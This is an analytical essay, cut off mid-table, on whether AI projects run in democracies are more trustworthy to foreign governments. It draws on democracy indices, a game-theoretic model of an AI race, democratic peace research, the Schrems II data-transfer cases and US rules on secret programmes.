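# Are Democracies' AI Projects More Trustworthy to Other Countries?

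## What outsiders are asked to trust, and the argument in outline

An AI project is an effort to build advanced AI, run either by a state or by a company under that state's laws. The leading projects are in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, and many American policymakers and company heads think the rest of the world has more reason to trust the ones in democracies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". They also cite Sam Altman of OpenAI for the view that a democratic vision of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. Whether a democracy's project deserves trust matters a good deal to outsiders, meaning governments and people outside the project's home country.

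The claim rests on regime type, which is how a country chooses and constrains its rulers. In a democracy, voters can remove their leaders in free elections, and courts, a legislature and a free press check those leaders between elections. In an autocracy, voters cannot remove their rulers, although generals, party bosses or other elites may still be able to punish them.

### What a foreign government may fear

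A project can do unintended harm. Its developers may lose control of a system, or release one that criminals use to attack hospitals and banks abroad, and foreigners have no vote on how much of this risk to run. Katzke and Futerman give an example involving superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose the US government believes that building such a system carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as loss of control. On those numbers, it goes ahead. A Kenyan citizen faces the same 10% risk, had no say in the decision, and may not agree that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction.

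Hostile use is a different worry, because it arises when the system works as its owners wish. A government could use advanced AI to spy on other countries, break into their networks or coerce them. In the extreme case, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

Other countries also face the risk of broken promises. A government may assure them that it will not develop some dangerous capability, or that foreign customers will keep their access to a model in a crisis. A country that believes the assurance usually gives something up in return, perhaps a project of its own. If the government then breaks its promise, that country is worse off than if the government had promised nothing.

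How friendly a government is doesn't determine how careful its laboratories are, so evidence about one of these fears is little help in judging the others.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the different kinds of outsider

Outsiders trust a project when they believe, strongly enough to act on it, that the project will not harm them. Trustworthiness is how far that belief would be correct, whether or not outsiders hold it. A public may trust a reckless developer, and a suspicious rival may distrust a safe project because it cannot tell that the project is safe. Opinion surveys measure trust. The claim about democracies is mainly about trustworthiness, with the further suggestion that outsiders can recognise it.

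Outsiders also differ in what they have to lose. An ally of the United States such as Japan has little reason to expect an attack from an American project and more reason to worry about accidents, or about depending on a supplier that might cut it off. A rival such as China worries first about hostile use. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival would rationally see any project that might disable its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence. It might then consider a preventive attack on data centres and chip factories, to stop the other state from becoming too strong later. Most countries are neither allies nor rivals in this contest. They have little leverage over either side but would share in the consequences of an accident. A democracy could be a safe partner for its allies and a danger to its rivals, so Canadian confidence in an American laboratory is poor evidence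 about whether China should trust it.

Companies own many of the leading projects, but foreign governments have several reasons to consider the states involved too. A company's staff and data centres are on some state's territory, and that state can subsidise the work, forbid exports or order the company to cooperate. Its armed forces can also become a customer. Company leaders often describe their work as part of a national contest, and Katzke and Futerman think that statements like Amodei's give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence. That recommendation gives Chinese military planners little reason to care who owns a laboratory.

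But the same planner's colleagues in a trade ministry who are buying translation software can reasonably treat the seller as a business that has its own reputation to protect and may even resist its government in court. The higher the stakes, the safer it is for an outsider to assume that the state will get what it wants from the company.

### How researchers measure regime type

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. It asks experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to score several hundred features of the political system, such as media censorship or the impartiality of officials, and combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on the Liberal Democracy Index, which covers free and fair elections, the freedoms that make them meaningful,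 checks on the executive by courts and the legislature, and equal civil liberties under the law.

Nord and colleagues also sort countries into four groups. For the end of 2025, they count 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies (which hold free elections but have weaker checks and liberties), 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies, including China. Twenty-one countries lie so close to the border between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

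The other widely quoted measure, *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), covers 167 countries and territories. It is published by EIU, the research arm of The Economist Group. Assessors score each indicator 0 or 1, or sometimes 0.5. The indicators are grouped into five categories (electoral process, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties), and a country's score out of 10 is the average of its five category scores. This description of the scoring comes from *Is the Economist Intelligence Unit’s Democracy Index little more than a joke*, a critical article on the political science blog The Loop. The article criticizes EIU for not disclosing how many experts it consults or what their backgrounds are.

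A foreign ministry that decided to trust democracies would first have to choose an index, because indices disagree about whether the United States is one. V-Dem lowered the country's score from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62. That is by far the largest one-year fall in an American record going back to 1789, and it moved the country from liberal to electoral democracy. EIU lowered its score by only 0.2 points, to 7.65 out of 10, and kept the label "flawed democracy" that it has used since 2016. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* includes two more ratings. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the country 81 out of 100 and still counts it as "free". The Polity Project, which no longer publishes annual updates, wrote in January 2025 that the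 United States "is no longer considered a democracy".

An outsider might do better to look at single institutions. In Nord and colleagues' scores, legislative constraints on the American executive fell from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Their scores for elections stayed level, partly because V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in years that have one. EIU also credits the courts with limiting the country's decline. Its sharpest American downgrade, from 6.43 to 5.71, is for the functioning of government, where it found less transparency and a less effective civil service. In 2025, an outsider counting on Congress to expose a reckless AI programme had much more cause for concern than one counting on judges to enforce a contract.

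Constraint also exists outside democracies. *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (Hyde and Saunders 2020) reviews research suggesting that democratic and autocratic leaders can often reach similar levels of domestic constraint, with similar results in many areas of foreign policy. Predictability doesn't match regime type exactly either. EIU generally finds lower operating risk for businesses in more democratic countries, but it names China and the Gulf states as exceptions where the risk is notably low.

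A more basic limit is that the Liberal Democracy Index and the five EIU categories describe how a government treats the people it rules. A foreigner needs a further argument to draw conclusions from them about how that government treats people in other countries.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Each government would prefer mutual restraint, because racing could bring on a war, a loss of control, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. But each would still rather race than hold back alone. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Trust would not matter if the race were a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if the other is certain to hold back.

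This example uses invented numbers to show how much trust a government needs to choose restraint. The table gives one government's payoffs, with higher numbers better.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in this government's judgment, that the other will hold back. Then:

- holding back is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average;
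- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3. At 60% confidence, racing has the higher expected payoff, 2.6 to 2.4, but at 75%, holding back does, 3 to 2.75.

Regime type matters in this model when it moves the estimate across that line. If a government would give an autocratic rival a 60% chance of holding back and an otherwise identical democratic one 75%, it races against the autocracy but not the democracy. If democracy raises the estimate from 30% to 50%, the government races in both cases, and if the rise is from 80% to 95%, it holds back in both. Other states could therefore know that a democracy is more trustworthy than an autocracy and still treat the two the same way.

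How confident a government must be that its rival will hold back depends on two quantities. The first is what it loses by holding back alone instead of racing too (2 − 0 = 2 in the example), and the second is what it gains from mutual restraint over racing alone (4 − 3 = 1). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the two, or 2/3. Katzke and Futerman use other illustrative payoffs. Read to fit their definition of the game, these are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind, which puts the threshold at only 1/9. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still sustain it. With their payoffs, regime type would matter little, because a government would need only slight confidence in its rival. But if being left behind means being at a rival's mercy, and so scores −10 instead of 0 in the example above, the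 threshold rises to 12/13, about 92%. Very few governments of any type would inspire that much confidence in a rival. Much of the disagreement over whether restraint is realistic is about which of these sets of payoffs is closer to the truth.

Each side makes the same calculation. Even if China were convinced that an American government sincerely preferred mutual restraint, the United States would still race if it gave China less than a two-thirds chance of holding back. China would foresee this and race too. Restraint between a democracy and an autocracy therefore requires each to be confident that the other will hold back, and a belief that autocracies cannot be trusted makes restraint less likely, however trustworthy the democracy is.

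Governments can try to raise each other's estimates through verification, credible commitments and costly signals. Verification means checking, by technical means or inspection, that a state or company does what it says. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. A costly signal conveys a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not find it worth sending. Regime type might help with all three, or substitute for them where they are missing.

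Allies and uninvolved countries mostly face choices such as whether to run public services on a foreign model, or whether to give up a project of their own, rather than whether to race. The same reasoning applies. Relying on a foreign project makes sense only if a country is confident enough in it, and the more damage misplaced trust would do, the more confident the country needs to be.

### Four premises

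The case for trusting democracies more is seldom set out in full. It needs something like the following steps:

1. Leaders who answer to their citizens are less likely to use AI against foreigners.
2. Openness and independent checks let outsiders see what a project is building, and make carelessness less likely.
3. Democratic leaders pay for breaking their word. Political scientists call this an audience cost, the political price a leader pays for publicly giving their word and then going back on it.
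4. The commitments last, and so does the democracy that made them.

Each premise is comparative. For example, the argument requires that democratic leaders face heavier or more reliable consequences than autocrats do when they break a promise.

Not every outsider needs all four. An ally that worries only about accidents could rely on openness and independent checks, provided they stay in place. A rival considering whether to halt its own project needs far more: evidence that the other government does not mean to attack it, a way to see what that government is building, and a promise that government would suffer for breaking. It also needs all of this to survive elections and democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press or other checks in a democracy. An American presidential term lasts four years, and a rival that dismantles its project may need much longer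 than that to rebuild it.

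## Whether accountability to citizens protects foreigners

A government that voters can remove has a reason to treat them well. The first premise holds only if such a government also treats foreigners well, although they cannot vote it out. Amodei and his company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have made one of the fullest recent cases that the world is safer with democracies in the lead. Much of their case concerns what autocracies do to their own people.

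### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, starts by arguing that autocrats have always needed police, censors and soldiers to carry out their orders, and that powerful AI could do much of that work instead. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. Anthropic expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that human enforcers often have limits to how inhumane they will be, and that an autocracy run with AI would have no such limits. He lists four tools that would help such an autocracy: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and AI advice on strategy.

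Anthropic and Amodei make different claims about the danger to other countries. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic says, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology help autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent, and that cheap Chinese data centres would give the CCP influence over the countries that rely on them. In Amodei's worst case, one country's military has AI so advanced that fighting it would be like a war between mice and humans. If that country were also a surveillance state,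 the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship.

Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies should try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries that met its standards. By September he also wanted to slow the whole field down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies in democracies to coordinate on safety standards and limits, and asks democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

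Anthropic would profit from much of this. Tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips and models would hold back its competitors, and government help for American AI exports would enlarge its market. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said its customers include US government agencies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. The company may still be right, and Amodei also asks for rules that would bind it, such as compulsory outside testing of its strongest models. But a foreign ministry should read *2028* as warily as it would read an arms manufacturer's paper on the threat from a rival power.

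### Repression at home as evidence about conduct abroad

Most of the dangers to other countries that Anthropic lists would arise whichever government led in AI. An American company built Mythos Preview first, and Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. A country that runs its hospitals on American data centres gives Washington the same kind of influence that Anthropic fears Beijing would have. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter an attack. But he calls the argument that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a slight advantage in models becomes military domination.

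Outsiders have reason to prefer an American lead only if the American and Chinese governments would use a lead differently. Xinjiang is the main evidence that they would, but Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that other countries should ask whether that country is aggressive. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression. The magazine considers the American record of aggression far worse than China's, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland by force.

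I think the objection is right about what the question should be, but the magazine's answer is too quick.

China fought a border war with India in 1962, invaded Vietnam in 1979 and reserves the right to take Taiwan by force. It was also much weaker than the United States for most of that period, so whatever restraint it showed is poor evidence of how it would behave with a commanding lead in AI.

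Some repression does cross borders, as when a government sells surveillance systems to foreign police forces. Autocracy can also make a bad foreign policy last longer, because a ruler whom AI protects from revolt is harder to remove than a president who faces voters. These replies give outsiders some reason to care how China governs itself, but they don't show that it is more likely to attack anyone. To show that, the advocates need evidence of China's conduct abroad. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts China holding competitive advantage over the US* quotes Amodei as saying that China's government "has behaved aggressively on the world stage", which is the right kind of claim, but outsiders would still have to compare that behaviour with America's.

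Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, separates three fears that people conflate when they talk about China winning. China might conquer other countries, which Panickssery considers unfounded. It might gain so much prestige that others copy its system. Or its regime might become so secure that nobody could overthrow it. The last is mainly a loss to people who hope the regime will fall, and Chinese officials have reason to think American AI companies are among them. Amodei wants to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and wants a coalition with the strongest AI to contain them.

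Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most serious threat, after the CCP. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools that need very few operators could get round them. Those safeguards protect citizens, as do most of the new limits he proposes. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons but accepts a case for using them against foreign adversaries, and he would stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. The international taboo he calls for could also give foreigners some protection. It does not exist yet, but under it large-scale AI surveillance and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons could count as crimes against humanity.

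### The question from a third country

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked what life would be like for a non-citizen if the US government (USG) could make an artificial general intelligence (AGI) serve its national interest, and what it would be like if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could. Tomás B. is a citizen of neither country and posted the question on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk.

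According to several replies, American voters, courts, the press and nonprofit groups might stop a few people from using an early system to seize power. Foreigners would benefit too, since a dictator in Washington would be dangerous to everyone. These institutions are less help when Americans approve of what their government does abroad, or hardly notice it. In the comments on *China won't win the AI race* (2026), a later post on the forum, its author notes that the United States has already imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. With AI, it could automatically cut off people anywhere in the world for activism or opinions it disliked, and very few of them would be American voters.

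Other participants appealed to values, arguing that American political thought claims rights for all human beings, while Chinese tradition gives less weight to people outside one's own group. One commenter objected that a government that considers its values universal has more reason to impose them, which makes domination of the world by a single power more likely, while a Chinese system might leave foreigners alone even if it considered their ways inferior. Another doubted that the two populations differ so much, citing a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel. In survey data from 87 countries, the gap between Asia and the West in support for personal freedom and democracy disappeared once he controlled for education and access to knowledge. Popular values matter, however, only if the population has some control over the project. One participant complained that defenders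 of an American lead tended to compare ordinary Americans with Chinese leaders.

One commenter said the assumption seems natural to the people who make it because most of them are Americans or live in allied countries. They would have a say in an American-led future, or could at least expect the treatment that the United States has usually given its allies. The commenter thought everyone else should "not trust the US natsec [national security] framing". Others thought that even the old expectations no longer held, because Donald Trump's administration was more willing than earlier ones to push against legal limits. The 2026 post was written by a citizen of an American ally, who would probably still prefer an American win if the responsible use of AI were the only issue, but could see why much of the world would feel differently.

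### What the democratic peace covers

Political scientists have studied a version of this question using two centuries of data on wars. In *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983), Michael Doyle argued that secure liberal states had not gone to war with one another, although they had often fought other kinds of state. Researchers call this pattern between pairs of countries the dyadic democratic peace, while the monadic version holds that democracies are more peaceful towards everyone. American elections would reassure a Chinese or Saudi official only if the monadic version were true.

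The evidence for the dyadic version is strong. In *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace* (1993), Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett found that pairs of democracies had fewer armed disputes than other pairs of states from 1946 to 1986, even after controlling for wealth, growth, alliances, shared borders and relative military strength. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa replied in *Polities and Peace* (1995) that democracies were not significantly less likely to fight each other before 1914, and that a common Soviet enemy could explain the peace among them after 1945. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that an overlooked cause would have to be 47 times more common among democratic pairs than among other pairs to explain the whole pattern. A shared enemy may be part of the explanation, but few causes could meet that standard alone.

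Support for the monadic version is much weaker. In a 1976 study, Melvin Small and David Singer compared democracies with other states from 1816 to 1965 and found little difference in how prone they were to war. Stephen Quackenbush and Michael Rudy found no support for the idea in *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace* (2009). Some scholars disagree, notably Rudolph Rummel, who argued that freer states are less violent in general. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks found that civilian autocracies whose elites could punish the leader were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies were, while personal dictators and military rulers were more likely to. Her result suggests that foreigners had less to fear from China's collective leadership after Mao than they do from China under Xi Jinping, who has removed most of the limits on his own power.

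The proposed mechanisms help to explain why democracies might be at peace only with each other. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens would hesitate to approve a war because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. That should restrain a democracy whoever its opponent is, but most studies do not find such general restraint. A second explanation, based on norms, is that democracies settle disputes at home by compromise and expect other democracies, but not autocracies, to do the same. Doyle thought that liberal principles could even increase hostility towards governments that rule without their people's consent.

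*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, attributes the peace between democracies to their leaders' need to stay in office. A democratic leader depends on the support of a large part of the population and cannot win it with private favours, so a failed war is especially dangerous to that leader's career. Democracies therefore avoid wars they might lose and put great effort into those they fight, which makes them unattractive targets for each other. Weak states lack this protection, so the theory is consistent with the many colonial wars that democracies fought.

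Both Kant's argument and this later one imply that AI could weaken a democracy's restraint just as its lead grows. If autonomous weapons and cyberattacks let a democracy win without casualties or higher taxes, its voters lose much of their reason to object, and its leaders run less risk of a humiliating defeat.

Sebastian Rosato, in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), argues that the mechanisms behind the theory fail even between democracies. If democracies trusted and respected each other, the United States should not have worked covertly against elected governments during the Cold War, as it did in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. If voters reliably punished costly wars, democratic leaders who fought them should have lost office more often than autocrats. Rosato found no clear difference, and the autocrats were more likely to suffer exile, prison or death. He attributes the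 peace after 1945 largely to American power over western Europe and the Americas. Branislav Slantchev, Anna Alexandrova and Erik Gartzke replied in 2005 that democratic peace theories are probabilistic, so a list of exceptions cannot refute them. Their reply defends the statistical pattern, but an individual country can still be one of the exceptions, as Chile was in 1973.

Autocracies make up about half of the world's governments, and the democratic peace gives them no good reason to expect gentler treatment from a democracy with advanced AI than from another autocracy. Japan or Germany can reasonably conclude that an American attack is very unlikely, but they should not extend that conclusion to espionage, economic pressure or covert interference, because researchers in this field count wars and armed disputes.

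### Schrems II and the privacy of foreigners

Court cases in the EU have exposed a difference between how a democracy protects its own citizens and how it protects foreigners. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection is not "essentially equivalent" to its own. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems complained to Ireland's data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that allowed such transfers in 2015. It struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, on 16 July 2020 in the judgment known as Schrems II.

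Congress gave Americans more protection from intelligence surveillance than it gave foreigners abroad. To wiretap an American for intelligence purposes, an agency generally has to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe the person is an agent of a foreign power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act drops that requirement for foreigners outside the United States. Agencies can compel American communications companies to hand over a foreigner's messages if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence. A special court reviews the general procedures each year, but it does not approve individual targets. The government counted 268,590 targets in 2023. The law forbids agencies to target Americans this way, wherever they are.

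The European judges found that Section 702 contained no adequate limits to protect non-Americans, and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against US authorities in court. Under Privacy Shield they could complain to an ombudsperson at the State Department, but that official could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

American voters cared about surveillance, and accountability to them made legislators fight over their constituents' privacy. When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, a proposal to require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. The proposal would not have protected the foreigners whose messages the agencies had collected.

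Europeans obtained better terms because American companies needed their data. In October 2022 President Biden ordered that signals intelligence be necessary and proportionate, whatever the nationality of the people affected, and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear foreigners' complaints. The companies were under real pressure, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer Europeans' data to the United States. The European Commission approved a new arrangement for such transfers that July. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, judging the American safeguards as they had stood in 2023, and Latombe appealed.

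China does not appear to offer foreigners more protection. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million because the company had not shown that European users' data had equivalent protection when staff in China could access it. China has no equivalent of the American review court for Europeans. As a democracy, the United States had laws that gave Schrems something specific to challenge, and its government responded, though only after a foreign court had put American companies' business at risk.

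Few countries have that kind of leverage. Only people from places that the US attorney general designates can use the review court, and by the end of 2024 these were the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. If a Kenyan company sends its documents to an American AI service, the US government can very likely use Section 702 to compel the provider to hand them over. Until recently, the company had some practical protection because human analysts had limited time. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications.

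## Openness and secrecy in democracies and autocracies

The second premise is that a democracy's openness lets outsiders see what its AI projects are building, and that independent checks make the people running those projects more careful. For example, a Kenyan company cannot vote against American surveillance, but it can at least read about it in American newspapers.

### How information gets out of a democracy

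Suppose the US Department of Defense starts an AI programme that other countries would want to know about. Its officials have to ask Congress for money, and congressional committees publish budget documents and question officials in hearings, many of them public. Members of the opposition party sit on those committees and gain if they can show that the programme is wasteful or dangerous. Contractors advertise for engineers, apply for building permits and sometimes sue the government, and court filings are normally open to anyone. Journalists piece this together and interview former employees. An employee who thinks the programme is illegal can go to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a newspaper, and the newspaper can usually print what it gets. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the press from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A foreign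 embassy in Washington can follow most of this at little cost.

However, nobody in that chain acts on behalf of foreigners. Politicians want votes, litigants want money and journalists want readers, so a programme that harms only people abroad may attract little attention.

In China most of these channels are missing, because there is no opposition party and the courts and press answer to the Communist Party. Outside researchers have still documented the detention camps in Xinjiang, using satellite images and construction tenders that local governments had posted online. In 2021 American researchers found more than 200 new missile silos in China's western deserts by searching commercial satellite photographs. Any government has trouble hiding large buildings, including data centres, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what software it is running.

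### What researchers have measured

*Democracy and Transparency* (2011), by James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland, found that democracies left fewer gaps in the World Bank's statistics than non-democracies did, even after controlling for national income. Governments supply many of these figures, and a gap often means that a government did not collect a number or chose not to share it. The three researchers also built an index of transparency, which Hollyer, Ge and colleagues (2024) have updated using 228 of the Bank's variables. The index scores each country on which figures it reported, using estimates of how hard each figure is to report and how well reporting it distinguishes open governments from closed ones.

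Democracies disclose more on average, but autocracies vary widely in how much they disclose. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland found that autocracies that publish more are more likely to fall to mass protest. They argue that some rulers publish anyway because they fear their own generals and ministers more than they fear the public. If citizens are well informed, a split among the leaders could bring down the whole regime, so potential plotters have a reason to stay loyal. A ruler who has already removed his rivals has less to gain from publishing.

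On that reasoning, China should have become more secretive as Xi Jinping removed the limits on his power. In one episode that fits, its statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate in August 2023, when the rate had just reached a record 21.3%, and resumed months later with a new method that produced lower figures. Elected leaders dislike bad numbers too. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, but the bureau kept publishing.

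These figures cover jobs, trade and schools, and a government that publishes them promptly may still hide its weapons. Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, argues that some democracies can keep national security secrets while they are useful and still expose them afterwards, because their legislatures have investigative powers, their press is free, and their freedom of information laws cover security matters. Citizens can then support policies they are not yet allowed to see, knowing that they can punish any abuse later. He tested this with a Bradley–Terry model, which rates contestants by who beats whom. Democracies with strong oversight were more likely to win international disputes than democracies without it, and they could expect to inflict more casualties on their enemies.

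That helps such a democracy and its allies. But a rival learns that oversight makes its opponent more formidable, and it has little reason to think the overseers will protect foreigners' interests. Helga Hernes, a former head of the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, writes in a review of Colaresi's later book that these bodies rarely deal with foreign policy and mostly examine surveillance of the state's own citizens. The political scientist Tobias Gibson argues in *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (Good Authority, 2014) that Congress needs to vet secret actions while they are happening. He also doubts that adding more overseers would help, since each could leave the tedious work to the others.

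### When openness misleads

More information about a government can leave outsiders with a worse understanding of it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises a 1999 study by Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord of seven crises between 1812 and 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Finel and Lord found that openness often made the crises worse.

Their clearest example is the war of June 1967 between Israel and Egypt. Israeli newspapers highlighted their leaders' most warlike statements and also reported that the public was divided about what to do. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could find support for almost any view of Israel in this coverage. He took the divisions to mean that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain.

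When Britain and France, both open societies, quarrelled over the upper Nile in 1898, newspapers in both countries played up threats, played down conciliatory remarks and reported views that no minister had authorised. Secret talks between the governments helped to contain the crisis, which ended when France accepted a humiliating defeat.

The study covers only seven crises, and it leaves out any dispute that openness settled before it became a crisis. But it does show that a free press can mislead foreigners without printing anything false. In a later book, which FAS's *The Limits of Transparency* reviews, Lord points out that accurate information can also be dangerous, because openness may reveal that a country is weak, which invites attack, or that it really is hostile.

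Officials also garble their own government's messages. Casler and Jost (2025) compare India in two crises, before and after it reformed the way its leaders worked with diplomats and soldiers. In 1962, when leaders and officials had little routine contact, India sent China confused signals about their disputed border. Casler and Jost think China's resulting misjudgments helped start the war that year. By the 1965 war with Pakistan, Indian leaders were consulting and monitoring their officials more closely. Their messages got through, which helped the two countries reach a settlement at Tashkent in 1966. India was a democracy both times, so regime type cannot explain the difference.

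Like Nasser, a Chinese official who follows the American debate on AI can choose which evidence to rely on. The congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project and Amodei's proposal to slow the field down are both public, though neither is government policy.

### How the United States keeps programmes secret

The Department of Defense protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, which are closed even to people with a top-secret clearance unless the department has specifically admitted them. The Federation of American Scientists describes three levels. The government admits that "acknowledged" programmes exist. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is secret, though the department must still report it to Congress. "Waived" programmes are exempt from the normal reports, and the department may restrict knowledge of them to eight senior members of Congress.

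Those eight are the chairs and senior minority members of the four House and Senate committees on armed services and appropriations. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the department must notify the committees and wait 30 days before starting a Special Access Program. The law also required annual reports on each programme's cost and milestones, but according to an editorial note, this requirement ended in December 2021. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including an item in a report would damage national security, he can leave it out, but he must give the item and his reasons to the eight.

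A parallel system has looser timing rules. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* allows the Secretary to start such a programme first and notify the committees up to ten days later, if waiting would do exceptionally grave damage. Since 2021, the same law has also forbidden the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from reducing the defence committees' access to classified programmes.

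Covert action, meaning operations to influence conditions abroad in which the United States intends to hide its role, has separate rules and a different group of eight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the president must approve each operation in a written "finding" and notify the intelligence committees of both chambers. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in the House and the Senate, and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. After 180 days he must either show the finding to the full committees or explain why he still cannot. For other sensitive intelligence work, custom allows him to tell only a "Gang of Four", which excludes the party leaders. Secret military activities in support of a larger campaign fall outside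 the covert-action rules, and Congress often hears of them only afterwards.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds several gaps in these rules. A president can delay telling anyone as long as he informs the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. When the 180 days are up, he can declare that the extraordinary circumstances continue. Patell and Guest think a president could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely, and they suggest tightening the rules, partly to reassure rivals.

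The few legislators who learn a secret may be unable to do much with it. In July 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter complaining that he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a copy so he could later prove he had objected.

Even so, half of the eight members who hear about a waived programme belong to the party that does not hold the presidency, and no opposition politician in China hears anything comparable. But foreign governments cannot see this check working. Patell and Guest note that the department might protect weapons developed with powerful AI as Special Access Programs. If it does, rivals will be especially unlikely to read about the projects they fear most.

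### Five secrets and how they came out

Three of the best-known state secrets of the past century belonged to democracies and two to autocracies.

| Case | What governments hid | From whom | For how long | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The building of an atomic bomb | Enemies, the Soviet Union, the public and most of Congress | 1942–1945 | Spies told Moscow; the US told everyone else after bombing Hiroshima |
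| Crypto AG | CIA and West German ownership of a cipher-machine firm | Its government customers, including allies | 1970–2020 | Journalists obtained an internal CIA history |
| NSA surveillance | Mass collection of phone records and internet messages | The public everywhere and much of Congress | 2001–2013 | Partial press reports, then Edward Snowden's documents |
| Soviet biological weapons | A programme that a treaty had banned | The treaty's other members | About 20 years, to 1992 | An accident, a defector and a presidential admission |
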